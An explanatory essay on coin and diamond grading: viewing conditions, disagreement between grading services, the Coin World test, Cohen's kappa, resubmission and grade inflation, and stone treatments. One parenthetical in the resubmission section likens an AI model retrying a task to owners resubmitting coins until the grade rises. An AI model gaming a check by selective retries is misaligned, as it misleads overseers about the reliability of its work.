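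Graders agree more closely on the order of work. They first look at both sides without a lens, for a general impression of colour, lustre and appeal, and only then magnify. They also keep the coin moving. The Royal Canadian Mint suggests starting with the coin tipped at 45 degrees, and Fazzari has the grader tip it slightly up and down while rotating it through a full circle. He complains of collectors who stare at a motionless coin through a loupe for ten or twenty seconds. Lustre and fine marks show up as changes in reflection, so a single fixed angle would hide some of what the grader needs to see. The convention is therefore a movement, which is harder to write down and check than an angle.

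Coin grading has no equivalent of the 10x rule for diamonds that sets a single magnification for judging wear. By custom, graders use a range of low magnifications and a particular type of lamp, but much depends on personal preference.

Professionals also disagree about which lamp to use. The grader Ron Drzewucki, in *Ron Drzewucki's Grading Coins*, accepts only a desk lamp with an incandescent bulb, either 75 or 100 watts depending on preference. *The 10 Most Important Grading Tips* recommends halogen or another intense pinpoint source, which Drzewucki and Fazzari both reject. A columnist in Numismatic News' *Fluorescent Light Coin Examinations* agrees that incandescent light is best for finding scratches, but warns that its glare can hide friction on the high points. He examines almost every coin twice at 7x, once with a hand lens under a 100-watt bulb and once with a microscope under fluorescent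 light.

If he is right, the customary lamp is weakest at the boundary between About Uncirculated and Mint State, where a trace of friction decides the grade. His view is compatible with the association's warning, since a lamp that hides scratches may still show rubbing. But a grader who uses both lamps will find more faults than one who uses either alone, and may grade lower. A fixed lamp would make their results easier to compare, but they would miss some defects.

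### Grade 70 and the warning against strong lenses

The clearest fixed threshold is at the top of the scale. NGC defines a 70 as a coin with "no post-production imperfections at 5x magnification", according to The Royal Mint's *NGC Coin Grading Scale*. Like the definition of a Flawless diamond, this rules out imperfections at a fixed magnification but makes an exemption, in this case for faults that arose while the mint was making the coin. PCGS's 2004 guide also used a 5x glass, and did not count minor die polish or light die breaks on coins struck for circulation.

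The magnification also varies by source. Greysheet defines a 70 by what is visible at 8x, and the Royal Canadian Mint gives a range of 5x to 8x. A coin with a mark visible at 8x but not at 5x could therefore qualify as a 70 under NGC's definition but not under Greysheet's. The difference matters mostly for modern coins, because hardly any older ones come close to 70. Coins that the US Mint sells directly to collectors fetch several times as much when graded 70 as when graded 69, though many collectors can barely tell the two grades apart, according to Collectors Key.

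For grades below 70, graders warn against too much magnification, partly because a stronger hand lens is smaller and has to sit closer to the coin, so it blocks more of the light and shows less of the surface at once. Fazzari says 10x is the most common magnifier he sees at coin shows, and considers it "far too much magnification to easily grade a coin". He keeps stronger lenses for checking whether a coin is genuine. The 10x magnification that defines clarity in a diamond is thus a poor choice for grading a coin, as the difference in size would suggest. A Morgan dollar is about 38 millimetres across, and a one-carat round diamond is about 6.5 millimetres.

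The other reason is that most grades describe a coin's overall state, such as how much lustre remains or whether the marks distract the eye, and a strong lens draws attention to flaws that matter little to that state. The Royal Canadian Mint warns that people who concentrate on finding imperfections risk grading too low. CoinWeek's *What Coin Graders Look at When Grading Coins* gives similar advice, arguing that grading depends on eye appeal and not on "microscopic perfection". That argument is sound if a grade is meant to predict what a buyer will think of the coin, but less convincing if it is meant to record the coin's physical state. Graders disagree about which of these a grade is for.

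### Technical and market grading

*Technical grading* judges a coin by its physical state alone. *Market grading* takes into account what buyers will accept and pay for. Both use the same numbers, so an MS-62 from a technical grader may not mean the same thing as one from a market grader.

In the late 1970s, the association's grading service used technical standards and graded the two sides of a coin separately. A grade such as MS-65/MS-63 was informative but left buyers unsure what the coin was worth. PCGS, founded by several dealers, gave each coin one overall market grade and sealed it in a plastic holder with the number printed inside. Dealers could then trade coins without seeing them.

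There are arguments for market grading besides convenience. Morgan dollars lay in mint bags for decades and rubbed against each other, so many have friction on the cheek and hair. Dealers know that these coins never circulated because they took them straight from the sewn bags, but a rule that treated all friction as wear would call them used. Buyers also prefer an attractive AU-58 to a battered MS-60, and a market grader can move the better-looking coin up into the Mint State range so that the order of the grades follows the order of the prices. Insider recalls twice warning a leading dealer that a 1917 quarter was only About Uncirculated. The dealer insisted on buying it because he knew that the trade would accept it as an MS-65.

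Early American Coppers argues that a coin graded "Mint State" should show no wear. In its experience, early copper coins that the commercial services grade MS-61 or MS-62, and even MS-63, nearly always do. Its members also believe that commercial standards have loosened over the decades, which Bowers calls "gradeflation". This is a serious weakness for anyone comparing grades from different dates, because if a grade depends on what buyers accept, it can change with their taste while the coin stays the same.

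The club's own solution is to give two grades. The *sharpness grade* records wear alone, and the *net grade* also allows for damage such as corrosion, scratches or cleaning. To find the net grade, the grader imagines choosing between the damaged coin and an undamaged one of the same variety at the same price. Suppose the damaged coin is a cent with Very Fine detail but light pitting, and the undamaged one is a Fine 12. If the grader would rather own the Fine 12, the pitted cent's net grade is below 12. If the grader would rather own the pitted cent, its net grade is above 12, and if the choice is hard, its net grade is about 12.

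Graders make these deductions in whole grades because the points on the scale are not equal. A ten-point deduction lowers an About Uncirculated 50 to an Extremely Fine 40, which is still a very nice coin, but lowers a Fine 12 to a 2, which is close to the bottom of the scale. The club accepts that competent graders will reach different net grades for the same coin. Giving both numbers at least shows whether they disagree about the wear or about how much the damage matters, which a single market grade cannot show.

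### How a commercial service reaches a grade

At the services where Fazzari has worked, graders sit in a dark room, and most use a 75- to 100-watt incandescent lamp. According to CoinWeek, several people grade each coin, and a *finalizer* settles the grade and keeps it in line with the service's standards. For unworn coins, graders weigh contact marks, the sharpness of the strike, lustre and eye appeal. About 75% of the grade comes from the front of the coin, and the back can only lower it. CoinWeek adds that grading manuals may not state this weighting, so a newcomer would have to learn it from practice, as diamond graders seem to do with lighting.

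If someone has cleaned, scratched or repaired the coin, the service may withhold the number and give a "details" grade such as "AU Details, Cleaned". Otherwise it seals the coin with its grade. NGC adds a plus sign for coins near the top of their grade and a star for exceptional eye appeal, which partly separates beauty from the rest of the judgement. PCGS guarantees its grades. If it reviews a coin and finds that the original grade was too high, it pays the owner the difference in market value. This gives PCGS a financial reason not to grade too high, although PCGS itself decides whether the first grade was wrong.

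The American Numismatic Association's *Morgan Dollar Grading Set* quotes Bressett, who wrote the descriptions for the 1977 standards, as saying that grading takes "a good light, good magnification and about 20 years of experience". Software could in principle replace some of that experience by learning from photographs of graded coins, but lustre would be an obstacle because a still photograph captures the coin at one angle to the light, while a grader watches the reflection move. A program might count scratches quite well from a single picture, but it might need a series of pictures, taken as the coin or lamp turned, to tell an AU-58 from an MS-60.

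## Do graders who follow the same standard give the same grade?

Experienced graders often disagree by one grade, and on some coins by several. Soon after PCGS opened in 1986, someone sent it an 1893-S Morgan dollar so valuable that 11 of its graders examined it. David Hall, one of the company's founders, told Worden for *What's New in the Universe* (2006) that six graded it MS-64 and five MS-65. Two of those graders picked at random would have had about a 45% chance of agreeing.

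Graders can disagree for three reasons. The first is random error. The same person may call a borderline coin MS-64 in the morning and MS-65 in the afternoon. Because these errors have no consistent direction, averaging many opinions reduces them. The second is a steady difference in strictness, as when one service grades nearly every coin a step lower than its rival. Averaging won't remove this difference, but a buyer who knows about it can allow for it. The third is drift in the standard, so that a coin that earned MS-64 in 1990 would earn MS-65 today. If all graders drift together, they still agree with each other, so only comparing grades from different dates will reveal the change.

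### The Coin World test

The best-known test of coin graders comes from Coin World, an American weekly. Starting in 2002, it sent the same 15 coins to eight grading services over about a year, without telling them it was a test. It had bought the coins from its own advertisers, according to collectors who discussed the article in *CW Test of grading services*. The results appeared in the issue of 26 May 2003, according to collectors who replied to *Help Needed*, astrorat's request for a copy of the article.

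In *Great Article in Coin World This Week*, a forum thread started by Endo, a reader copied out the results for 13 of the coins. No coin got the same verdict from all eight services. The table shows the seven coins that PCGS gave a numerical grade. A grade below 60 means the service considered the coin worn.

| Coin | PCGS | NGC | SEGS | ANACS | ICG | ACG | PCI | NTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
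| 1926 quarter | 58 | 58 | 58 | None (plastic residue) | 63 | 63 | 64 | 64 |
| 1943 half dollar | 58 | 62 | 63 | 64 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 65 |
| 1901-O Morgan dollar | 61 | 61 | 61 (old cleaning) | 61 | 62 | 62 | 55 | 63 |
| 1903-S Morgan dollar | 35 | 25 | 30 | 45 | 35 | 35 | 40 | 40 |
| 1921-D Morgan dollar | 63 | 61 | 62 | 64 | 63 | 64 | 61 | 63 |
| 1853 gold dollar | 55 | 61 | 58 | 58 | 55 | None (cleaned) | 62 | 62 |
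| 1893-CC half eagle | 45 | None (cleaned) | 45 (cleaned) | 45 | 45 | 35 | 40 | 40 |

Every service gave a numerical grade to four coins, the half dollar and the three Morgan dollars. Comparing the services two at a time gives 112 pairs of grades for these coins. The two grades matched in only 20 pairs (18%) and were within one step of each other on the scale in 64 (57%). The widest gap was on the half dollar, which PCGS considered slightly worn and NTC graded six steps higher, at MS-65.

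The table also suggests why the services disagreed. PCGS and NGC both graded six of these coins. They agreed on two, and PCGS was lower on two and higher on two, so no fixed adjustment would have turned one company's grades into the other's. NTC was higher than PCGS on five coins out of seven and lower on only one, which looks more like a steady difference in strictness. Seven coins are too few to be sure of either pattern.

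The services disagreed even more about damaged coins. PCI graded a 1910 cent MS-65, ANACS gave it a net grade of Extremely Fine 40, and the other six called it cleaned, altered or "whizzed" (brushed to imitate lustre). By one collector's count, 11 of the 15 coins had problems of this kind, and several readers complained that people seldom send such coins for grading. The test may therefore overstate how much the services disagree on ordinary submissions. But three of the four coins that every service graded were Morgan dollars, which are easy to grade when worn. Even so, grades for the worn one ranged from 25 to 45.

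More seriously, the design did not test repeatability, as one subscriber pointed out in Endo's thread. NGC graded the 1903-S dollar 25 and PCGS graded it 35. If NGC had graded the coin again a month later, it might have repeated the 25 or given 35. Without second gradings, nobody can tell how much of the difference was between the companies and how much was random error within each.

Coin World nevertheless published Paul Richards's statistical analysis of the results that November. *Slabs or no slabs* (GarryN, 2003) reports that PCGS was the strictest service, followed by SEGS and NGC. According to the article, as quoted by Glen in *ACG MORE CONSISTAIN THEN PCGS*, Accugrade (ACG) had "the best consistency". This astonished collectors who considered Accugrade one of the worst services.

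One of them, Mark, argued in GarryN's thread that Richards's method, an analysis of variance, was flawed. If nine services graded every coin Very Good 8 regardless of condition and a tenth graded each coin properly, the nine would look consistent under this method and the tenth erratic, because only the tenth would give different coins different grades. Mark proposed sending the same coins to each company repeatedly to measure each one's consistency and strictness separately. Richards himself had warned that 15 coins were too few for firm conclusions, and in December the paper ran a statistician's scathing editorial on the analysis.

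### Agreement beyond chance

Even a well-designed test needs a way to allow for luck. Two graders who put most coins into the same grade will often agree, even if neither looks at the coins. *Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of objects on which the graders agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

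Suppose that two graders each grade 100 coins. The first calls 30 of them MS-63, 50 MS-64 and 20 MS-65, and the second calls 20 MS-63, 60 MS-64 and 20 MS-65. If they had handed out these grades at random, both would have said MS-63 for 30% × 20% = 6% of the coins, MS-64 for 50% × 60% = 30%, and MS-65 for 20% × 20% = 4%. Chance alone therefore gives 40% agreement. If the graders in fact agree on 70 coins, then

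κ = (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5.

The graders agree in 70% of cases, which is halfway between the agreement expected by chance and perfect agreement. An advertisement could truthfully report only the 70%, which would make the grading sound more consistent.

Kappa depends on the mix of objects as well as the graders. If both graders put 90% of the coins in one grade and 10% in another, chance agreement is 82%, and raw agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44. A laboratory that tests its graders on similar stones may therefore report a lower kappa than one whose stones vary widely, even if its graders are just as good. The basic formula also treats a one-grade disagreement the same as a six-grade one, though a weighted version counts near misses as partial agreement.

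Kappa also doesn't identify the cause of a disagreement. If one grader is always one step stricter than another, they never agree and kappa falls below zero, yet each could predict the other's grade perfectly. A collector in *CW Test of grading services* made the same point about prices, saying that if one service's MS-67 always equalled another's MS-66, buyers would pay the same for both.

### Reputation and strictness

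Dealers rated the services very differently from Richards's ranking. The Professional Numismatists Guild and another trade body, the Industry Council for Tangible Assets, surveyed their members in 2002, 2004 and 2006. *Coin Grading/Authentication Services* (Goldsborough, 2002, with later updates), a collector's guide, reports that in 2004 the members rated PCGS and NGC "superior" for grading accuracy and ANACS and ICG "average". It also cites the Coin World study as finding PCGS the least consistent of the eight services.

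The surveys measured reputation, since they didn't involve grading any coins. According to Fleur-de-Coin's *Coin grading survey*, the organisers of the first one wrote to more than 300 people, received 151 replies and rejected 11. Respondents scored seven services from 0 to 10 on criteria that included speed and the quality of the plastic holder. Accuracy on worn coins and accuracy on unworn coins each counted for 20%. The members rated Accugrade "unacceptable" overall.

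Several services objected. PCI's owner complained that PCGS paid the Guild to be its official grading service, and NGC took over that role in 2004. The Guild's members also sold coins in PCGS and NGC holders, so they had an interest in those companies' reputations. Coin World, meanwhile, had the same owner as ANACS, one of the services it tested. The dealers had at least handled far more than 15 coins, but a dealer may rate a service highly because it is strict, consistent or easy to sell coins from, and a single score does not separate these reasons.

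Prices have the same limitation, because a discount on a service's coins can reflect lenient grades, erratic grades or both. *Rare Coin Grading* (Cobin, 2014) measures each service's reputation by the share of the list price that dealers would pay for a coin they had not seen. In November 2013 it was about 83% for both PCGS and NGC, 65% for ANACS and 52% for PCI, so dealers evidently did not treat the same grade from different companies as equivalent. The reason for a discount matters to buyers, because an average discount compensates for leniency, but if grading is erratic, the buyer of any one coin may still pay far too much.

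There is less public evidence on whether diamond laboratories agree with each other. Cowing compared a measurement method with laboratory grades, not one laboratory with another, and GIA's reports do not reveal split opinions like those on the 1893-S dollar.

The trade's main dispute has been about how strictly laboratories grade. Anyone may use GIA's terms, and a laboratory that calls a stone VS2 where GIA would call it SI1 makes the stone easier to sell. In October 2014 Rapaport's online diamond exchange stopped listing stones with reports from EGL, a group of laboratories that many dealers considered lenient. Rapaport accepted that some variation between laboratories is normal, but considered it unfair to use GIA's terms with a looser standard. Giving the grade SI3 to a stone GIA would call I1 is a milder case, because the different name makes the leniency easier to detect than when a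 laboratory uses GIA's own label.

### The case against PCGS

In August 1990 the Federal Trade Commission charged that PCGS "has not provided objective or consistent grading". The company had advertised itself as "the world's most unbiased grading service", according to the Los Angeles Times' *O.C. Coin Firms Are Accused in FTC Complaints*. The complaint was about advertising, according to the Commission's press release, which a collector later reposted in *Inflated priced pcgs coins/Collectors will be in for a rude awakening*. PCGS had claimed that its coins removed all the risk associated with grading, which the Commission considered false because grading is partly subjective.

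PCGS settled without admitting liability. The consent decree barred it from misrepresenting its grading as objective, consistent or unbiased. For two years its advertisements had to warn that certification did not protect buyers against the normal risks of a volatile market, and it had to show its advertisements to the Commission before publishing them. In a letter to dealers that week, the company called the allegations "obviously untrue".

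Because of the settlement, no court weighed the evidence. The most specific public example came from Phoebe Morse, the Commission's New England director, in the Los Angeles Times' *The Rare-Coin Business Feels a New Tarnish* (1990). She described a coin that its owner sent to PCGS four, five or six times within six weeks and that received four different grades, from 62 to 66. Six weeks is too short for much drift, and only one company was involved, so the most likely explanation is random error, including the luck of which graders saw the coin. PCGS agreed that some dealers kept resubmitting coins but said that most coins received the same grade. Both accounts may be true, since Morse presumably chose a striking case. The article doesn't report how often PCGS repeated its own grade, which would have settled the question.

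Collectors have similar stories. One wrote in Glen's thread that PCGS had graded his 1852 silver three-cent piece MS-63, then AU-58, then MS-62.

### How resubmission raises grades

Dealers had good reason to keep resubmitting coins. In the summer of 1990, an 1884-S Morgan dollar was trading at $33,500 in MS-64 and $150,000 in MS-65, while PCGS charged roughly $25 to $100 to grade a coin. At $100 a try, the price difference would have covered the fees even if only one attempt in a thousand succeeded. The sealed holder was easy to break open. As Morse put it, "all you do is take a hammer to it." The trade called a coin that might get a higher grade next time a "shot coin".

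If each attempt has a chance *p* of producing a higher grade, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With a 20% chance each time, the owner has a 36% chance after two attempts and 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, after five. The coin and the graders' skill have not changed, and the owner has only stopped at a convenient moment. (An AI model that may attempt a task several times benefits from the same arithmetic.)

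Some coins are more likely than others to get a higher grade when resubmitted. A different choice of grader could easily have changed the result for the 1893-S dollar, but a coin in the middle of its grade might never move up. In *Current State of Certified Grading* (2016), Bowers tells of a dealer who submitted a 1916-D dime 24 times before its grade rose from MS-64 to MS-65. If each submission had a 20% chance of success, 23 failures in a row would happen only about once in 170 cases, so this dime's chance was probably much lower. Resubmitting it was still worthwhile because the higher grade added many thousands of dollars to the price.

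Random error would do little harm to the market as a whole if owners accepted whatever grade they got. If 1,000 coins all deserve MS-64, and a service gives the right grade 60% of the time, MS-63 20% of the time and MS-65 20% of the time, then grading each coin once puts 200 in MS-63 holders, 600 in MS-64 and 200 in MS-65. The average is exactly 64. If every owner instead resubmits until the coin reaches MS-65 or has been graded five times, about 672 coins end up as MS-65, 246 as MS-64 and 82 as MS-63, and the average rises to about 64.6. The graders are as accurate as before and no more generous, but the average rises because owners discard many of the low errors and keep the high ones.

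The service in this example also collects about 3,360 fees instead of 1,000. Bowers argues that the arrangement suits everyone involved, since the owner gets a more valuable coin and the service gets paid again. PCGS's guarantee against grading too high gives the company an opposing incentive.

Selection can also bias a grade without any resubmission, because a buyer who shops only for 70s tends to collect coins that were graded too generously. In *Falling short of MS-70*, a reader told Harper that he had bought six coins graded MS-70, removed them from their holders and sent them back to the services that had graded them. He said two came back as MS-69, three as MS-68 and one as MS-67. The result is less damning because no grade exists above 70, so any change had to be downwards, and because he may have marked the coins while opening the holders.

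### Has the standard itself moved?

A rising average can come from resubmission, a looser standard or both. In a June 1988 advertisement, PCGS promised that its standard would "not change … EVER!" because it was assembling a permanent set of reference coins. *How gradeflation encourages resubmissions* (Bowers, 2016) contrasts this promise with the history of Morgan dollars in Proof 68, a high grade for coins the mint made specially for collectors. In the 1980s an investor paid $100,000 for the only one that a leading service had graded that high. By 2016 PCGS and NGC had graded more than 350 at that level or better.

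The count is weak evidence that the standard changed. The services had graded millions more coins by then, and their totals may include the same coin several times if its owner kept resubmitting it. Bowers gives better evidence from Indian Head cents that services had recently graded Fine 12. The American Numismatic Association's standard for that grade requires every letter of LIBERTY to show, but on these coins some letters did not. Random error might explain a few such coins, but Bowers describes the mismatch as common among coins in newer holders and absent among those in 25-year-old holders.

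Hall acknowledged in 2006 that PCGS had changed how it applied the standard to a few series. He told Worden that in 1986 a commemorative gold coin had to be perfect to earn a 65, while a silver dollar could earn the same grade with a few marks on the cheek. PCGS later made its grading of the gold coins consistent with the rest. This probably made grades more comparable between types of coin, but it made a gold coin's 1986 grade less comparable with a later one.

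Hall also wished for a single dominant grading service because he thought it would reduce resubmissions and make grades more consistent. That would remove differences in strictness between companies but not random error within one company. The dealer with the dime, for example, sent it to the same service all 24 times.

Coins in old holders can help separate drift in the grading standard from the effects of resubmission. Goldsborough reports that older PCGS holders generally contain more strictly graded coins and sell for more. However, Donald Kagin, a dealer, argued at a 2006 meeting on grading that owners break out the best MS-65 coins to try for MS-66, so only the weakest stay in their holders. If the standard had stayed the same, coins still in old holders should then be rather poor for their grade, and buyers should pay less for them. Some buyers may be paying for the chance of an upgrade,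 but that chance is higher if graders have become more lenient.

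## What do fixed viewing conditions fail to show in diamonds and coins?

Even if graders always agreed, two stones or two coins with the same grade could differ in ways buyers care about, because some differences are too fine for the scale and others aren't part of the grade. People also alter stones and coins to get better grades. In addition, a scale made for one kind of stone may not suit another. Laboratories have responded by adding grades, comments and stickers, or by refusing to grade. Some of these remedies have made old and new grades harder to compare.

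### Two diamonds with the same grade

Cowing compares two diamonds of about one carat that GIA graded SI2. The 1.11-carat stone has a white crystal and a string of five smaller, dark inclusions, which together put it near the top of the grade. The 1.05-carat stone has a much larger crystal that also reflects in the facets. Cowing doesn't give the inclusion areas for this pair, but SI2 on his scale covers about a fourfold range in area. He thinks the cleaner stone should sell for much more, yet price guides valued the two equally. A buyer may notice the difference by looking at the stones but cannot learn of it from the grade alone.

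Disagreement between graders widens the range further. Rapaport (2014) considers a difference of one clarity grade between two reports reasonable, so a stone that one laboratory grades SI2 might get SI1 or I1 from another. On Cowing's scale, those three grades cover inclusions from about 160 to 1,280 micrometres across, a 64-fold range in area.

One remedy is to add a grade. According to JCK's *Why We Don’t Need SI3*, David Atlas, who ran a laboratory in Philadelphia, proposed SI3 in a 1991 article, and Tashey's laboratory, the Los Angeles branch of EGL, began using it in April 1992. Tashey and Roskin (1992) wrote in *European Gemological Laboratory Defines SI3* that dealers had already been trading stones as SI3 for several years without a written definition. They defined the grade as a very low SI2 and warned that it was "not, as some would hope, a good-looking I1". A typical SI3 inclusion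 measured 0.4 to 0.6 millimetres, which falls entirely within SI2 on Cowing's scale.

But EGL moved the neighbouring boundaries too. It tightened I1 slightly and, to protect SI2's standing, began to grade some very low SI1 stones as SI2. EGL's SI2 grade therefore covered a different set of stones in 1993 than in 1991.

Dealers also had little reason to use the grade as Tashey and Roskin intended. As JCK explains, they were unlikely to send a stone that GIA would grade SI2 to a laboratory that might call it SI3, but they had a strong incentive to send one that GIA would grade I1. Within about eight years, SI3 had come to mean the best of the I1 stones, and Tashey himself was defining it that way. Some dealers used the label for stones that laboratories had already graded I1. Atlas complained that SI3 was "not anything close to what I was calling for".

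Richard Drucker, who wrote the article, published a price guide that did not list SI3, while the competing Rapaport list had included it since May 1993. He therefore had a side in the dispute, but Tashey and Roskin's original definition supports his account of the change. Tom Yonelunas, who ran GIA's laboratory in New York, objected more generally that adding a grade would replace one difficult boundary with two. A finer scale is more informative only if graders can place the extra boundary consistently.

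According to Tashey and Roskin, GIA had nevertheless added grades itself, I3 in the 1960s and Internally Flawless in the 1970s, the latter because graders had been ignoring polish marks and blemishes on stones they called Flawless. A reader who knows this history can treat an old Flawless grade as covering both Flawless and Internally Flawless today. An old SI3 grade can't be translated this way, because laboratories and dealers disagreed about what it covered and its meaning changed over time.

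### Plus signs and stickers on coins

In 2010, PCGS and NGC introduced a plus sign that divides a grade without changing the numbers. An MS-64+ is still an MS-64, so a reader can ignore the plus and compare the coin with one graded in 1995.

A missing plus is harder to interpret. Graders could not award a plus in 1995, so its absence from a holder of that year is not evidence of the coin's quality. On a 2015 holder, a missing plus usually means that graders considered the coin and did not think it good enough. The plus gives owners another reason to resubmit a coin.

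Another remedy is a second opinion. In 2007 John Albanese, the founder of NGC, started Certified Acceptance Corporation (CAC) to review coins already in PCGS and NGC holders. CAC leaves the original grade on the label and adds a sticker to the holder, green if it considers the coin solid for its grade and gold if it considers the grade too low.

CAC accepts holders of different ages, so its stickers let buyers check coins from different decades against one company's standard. Neither a plus sign nor a new grade can do this for coins that stay in their old holders. However, CAC's graders can see the first grade before giving their own opinion, and the company offers to buy many of the coins it approves. A coin may lack a sticker either because CAC rejected it or because nobody submitted it.

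### Haze and graining

A scale of visible inclusions works poorly for flaws without clear edges. *Graining* is an irregularity in a diamond's crystal structure that disturbs light but, unlike a fracture, leaves no open space inside the stone. It may appear as whitish bands, reflective planes, or a general haze. Gemologists count the haze as graining, although tiny particles seem to cause it. These particles are too small to make out individually at 10x, so the grader sees only a loss of transparency.

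This matters most for expensive stones. *The Impact of Internal Whitish and Reflective Graining on the Clarity Grading* (King, Moses and Wang, 2006) reports that GIA most often finds whitish graining in diamonds of more than about four carats. Many of these diamonds have no solid inclusions, so graining alone may decide whether they are graded Flawless.

In 1970 Robert Crowningshield of GIA described some slightly misty diamonds in which he could find no particles "even under highest magnification". He wrote that the laboratory did not know what grade would be meaningful for them. The laboratory then changed its policy several times, as the table shows for a stone with noticeable whitish graining and no other flaws.

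| Period | Clarity grade | What the report showed |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s to late 1960s | Flawless or Internally Flawless | Nothing about graining |
| Early 1970s | Usually Flawless or Internally Flawless | A comment on graining or reduced transparency |
| Mid-1970s to about 1980 | Lower if graining was easy to see at 10x | A comment giving graining as the reason |
| About 1980 to mid-1980s | Lower if graining affected clarity | The same, plus a separate line for graining that did not affect the grade |
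| Late 1980s to 2006 | Lower if graining was severe enough | A comment giving the reason; milder graining only if significant |

In June 1970, GIA graded a diamond of more than 13 carats Internally Flawless but added that it was "near transparent due to unusual internal texture". In 1977, it graded a stone of more than four carats VVS1 because of extensive whitish graining.

The 1970 comment was a warning to the buyer and did not change what the grade meant. The later policy made the grade a better guide to how clear a stone looks, but similar stones could now have different grades depending on when GIA had examined them. King and colleagues acknowledge that people noticed apparent inconsistencies when they saw such stones together, and that GIA had left the trade unsure of its policy. During the 1980s, loosely defined methods had also led graders to count smaller and fainter areas of graining.

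By 2006 GIA's viewing conditions for graining were more detailed than those in its general clarity definitions. For the final look through a loupe, graders hold the stone two to three inches below two small fluorescent tubes, against a black background, and tilt it. If the graining disappears with slight movement, it probably won't affect the grade. The grader has to watch how the light changes, as coin graders do when judging lustre.

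The final check with a loupe also reduces one source of disagreement about borderline stones. With the microscope, graders sometimes reached different conclusions depending on whether the stone holder was on the left or the right, which was usually determined by the hand they favoured.

GIA's graders also use a set of reference diamonds that show increasing degrees of haze. Subtle haze typically gives a VVS grade, more noticeable haze seen through the top of the stone gives a VS, and haze obvious to the naked eye gives an SI. Under the policy of the 1960s, even a stone with obvious haze could have been graded Flawless if it had no other inclusions.

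### Fragility, visibility and beauty

The clarity grade is also a poor guide to whether a diamond might break. Graders weigh this risk, but durability appears only in the definition of the I3 grade. Two diamonds can both be graded VVS1 even if one has a minute fracture and the other only graining, which is not an open break. A buyer may be able to tell them apart from the diagram or comments on the report, but not from the grade.

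The grade also doesn't reliably show whether a flaw is visible without a lens, as the ring buyer found. *Dismantling Diamond Grading*, an opinion piece that cites prices from 1991, objects that the top eight clarity grades all lack inclusions visible to the eye, and asks, "What difference does an inclusion make if you can't see it?" One answer is that some buyers pay for rarity, even when they need a loupe to confirm it.

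The boundary between SI2 and I1 comes closest to a test of visibility to the naked eye, but dealers do not find it exact. Jeff Pancis, a New Jersey dealer, told JCK that he describes an SI3 diamond to customers as "an eye-clean I1". This contradicts GIA's definition, under which inclusions in an I1 should be easy to see without a lens. Still, the phrase is more informative than "SI3" because it keeps GIA's grade and adds what a ring buyer wants to know, that the inclusions are not visible to the naked eye. The buyer does have to trust the dealer's eyesight.

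Coins with the same numerical grade can differ in strike. One MS-65 may have a sharp design and a few marks, while another has fewer marks but a flatter design. PCGS and NGC therefore add a suffix for strike to the grades of some series. The back of the Mercury dime, which the US Mint made from 1916 to 1945, shows a bundle of rods tied with bands. If the central bands are fully separated, the services add "FB" ("Full Bands"). The 1945 dimes from Philadelphia are common in high grades but rare with full bands, and collectors pay far more for those that have them.

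Neither the suffix nor NGC's star for eye appeal changes the numerical grade. But under market grading, eye appeal may already have raised that grade, so a coin with a star can get credit twice for the same quality.

### Diamonds treated to look cleaner

An owner can also improve a diamond's grade by working on the stone. In laser drilling, a laser bores a narrow tunnel to a dark inclusion, and acid sent through the tunnel removes or bleaches it. The Federal Trade Commission gave an example in a December 2000 notice, in which an SI1 diamond becomes a VS2 when drilling removes a black inclusion. This one-grade improvement is plausible under Cowing's scoring, where an inclusion's high contrast can lower a stone by a full grade.

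Drilling has raised the stone's value, but it is still worth less than an undrilled VS2 because buyers prefer natural imperfections and untreated stones are rarer. The grade is still an accurate record of what someone sees at 10x, but a buyer who assumes that all VS2 stones of the same size and colour are worth about the same may overpay.

In 1996 the Commission decided that sellers need not disclose drilling. Thirteen comments opposed disclosure and one, from Rapaport, supported it, according to JCK's *The revised FTC guides*. The Diamond Manufacturers and Importers Association argued that drilling needed no more disclosure than cutting an extra facet, and that anyone could easily detect it with a 10x loupe.

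Two years later the same association joined a petition to require disclosure. The petitioners argued that technical advances were making drilling harder for consumers to detect, and that most diamonds sold in the United States were small stones without grading reports. The Commission then asked for evidence on value, and everyone who addressed the question agreed that drilled stones were worth less. The Commission changed its guides effective April 2001.

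GIA grades drilled diamonds, counts the drill holes as clarity features and marks them on the report's diagram. Old and new grades stay comparable because a VS2 grade still describes the stone's appearance at 10x magnification, and the diagram shows the treatment separately. But buyers can't tell from the grade alone that a stone was drilled, so they also need to see the report.

*Fracture filling* makes a crack in a diamond much harder to see without removing it, by filling it with glass that bends light almost as much as diamond does. In *The Characteristics and Identification of Filled Diamonds*, Koivula, Kammerling and colleagues (1989) had GIA's graders examine six diamonds before and after treatment. One improved in clarity from SI1 to VS2, another from I1 to SI2, and a third from below the bottom of the scale to I3. The other three kept their clarity grades, and four of the six dropped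 one grade in colour.

The cracks remained, so the better grades did not mean the stones were sounder. The improvement might also be temporary. When someone boiled a filled 1.22-carat diamond in sulphuric acid to clean it, the acid removed part of the filling and left a white cross just below the surface. Even a consistent grader could therefore give the same stone different grades before and after cleaning.

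GIA does not issue reports for diamonds with unstable treatments such as fracture filling. This keeps temporary improvements out of its grades, but only if its staff detect them. A filled crack often shows a "flash effect", a color change from orange to blue as the stone turns, which is sometimes visible through a 10x loupe. But Koivula and colleagues found no flash in some filled cracks.

Fracture filling is still difficult to detect, especially in finished jewellery. GIA's *Fracture-Filled Diamonds in Jewelry* (2025) describes a necklace and a pair of earrings whose settings hid parts of the stones. At 10x, graders at GIA's Mumbai laboratory saw rainbow-like reflections in three diamonds, but untreated cracks can also show rainbow colours. The graders identified the flash effect only at 40x, well above the 10x used for grading.

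### Cleaned and altered coins

Coin owners use similar methods. Besides whizzing, they may dip a coin in a mild acid, which removes tarnish along with a little of the surface. Repeated dips destroy the coin's real lustre. Some people cover marks with putty, which hides them for a time, as glass hides a crack in a diamond.

Two services can give a cleaned coin the same grade but tell buyers different things about its condition. In the Coin World test, SEGS and PCGS both graded the half eagle 45, but only SEGS noted the cleaning. The results do not show whether PCGS missed the cleaning or considered it too slight to mention.

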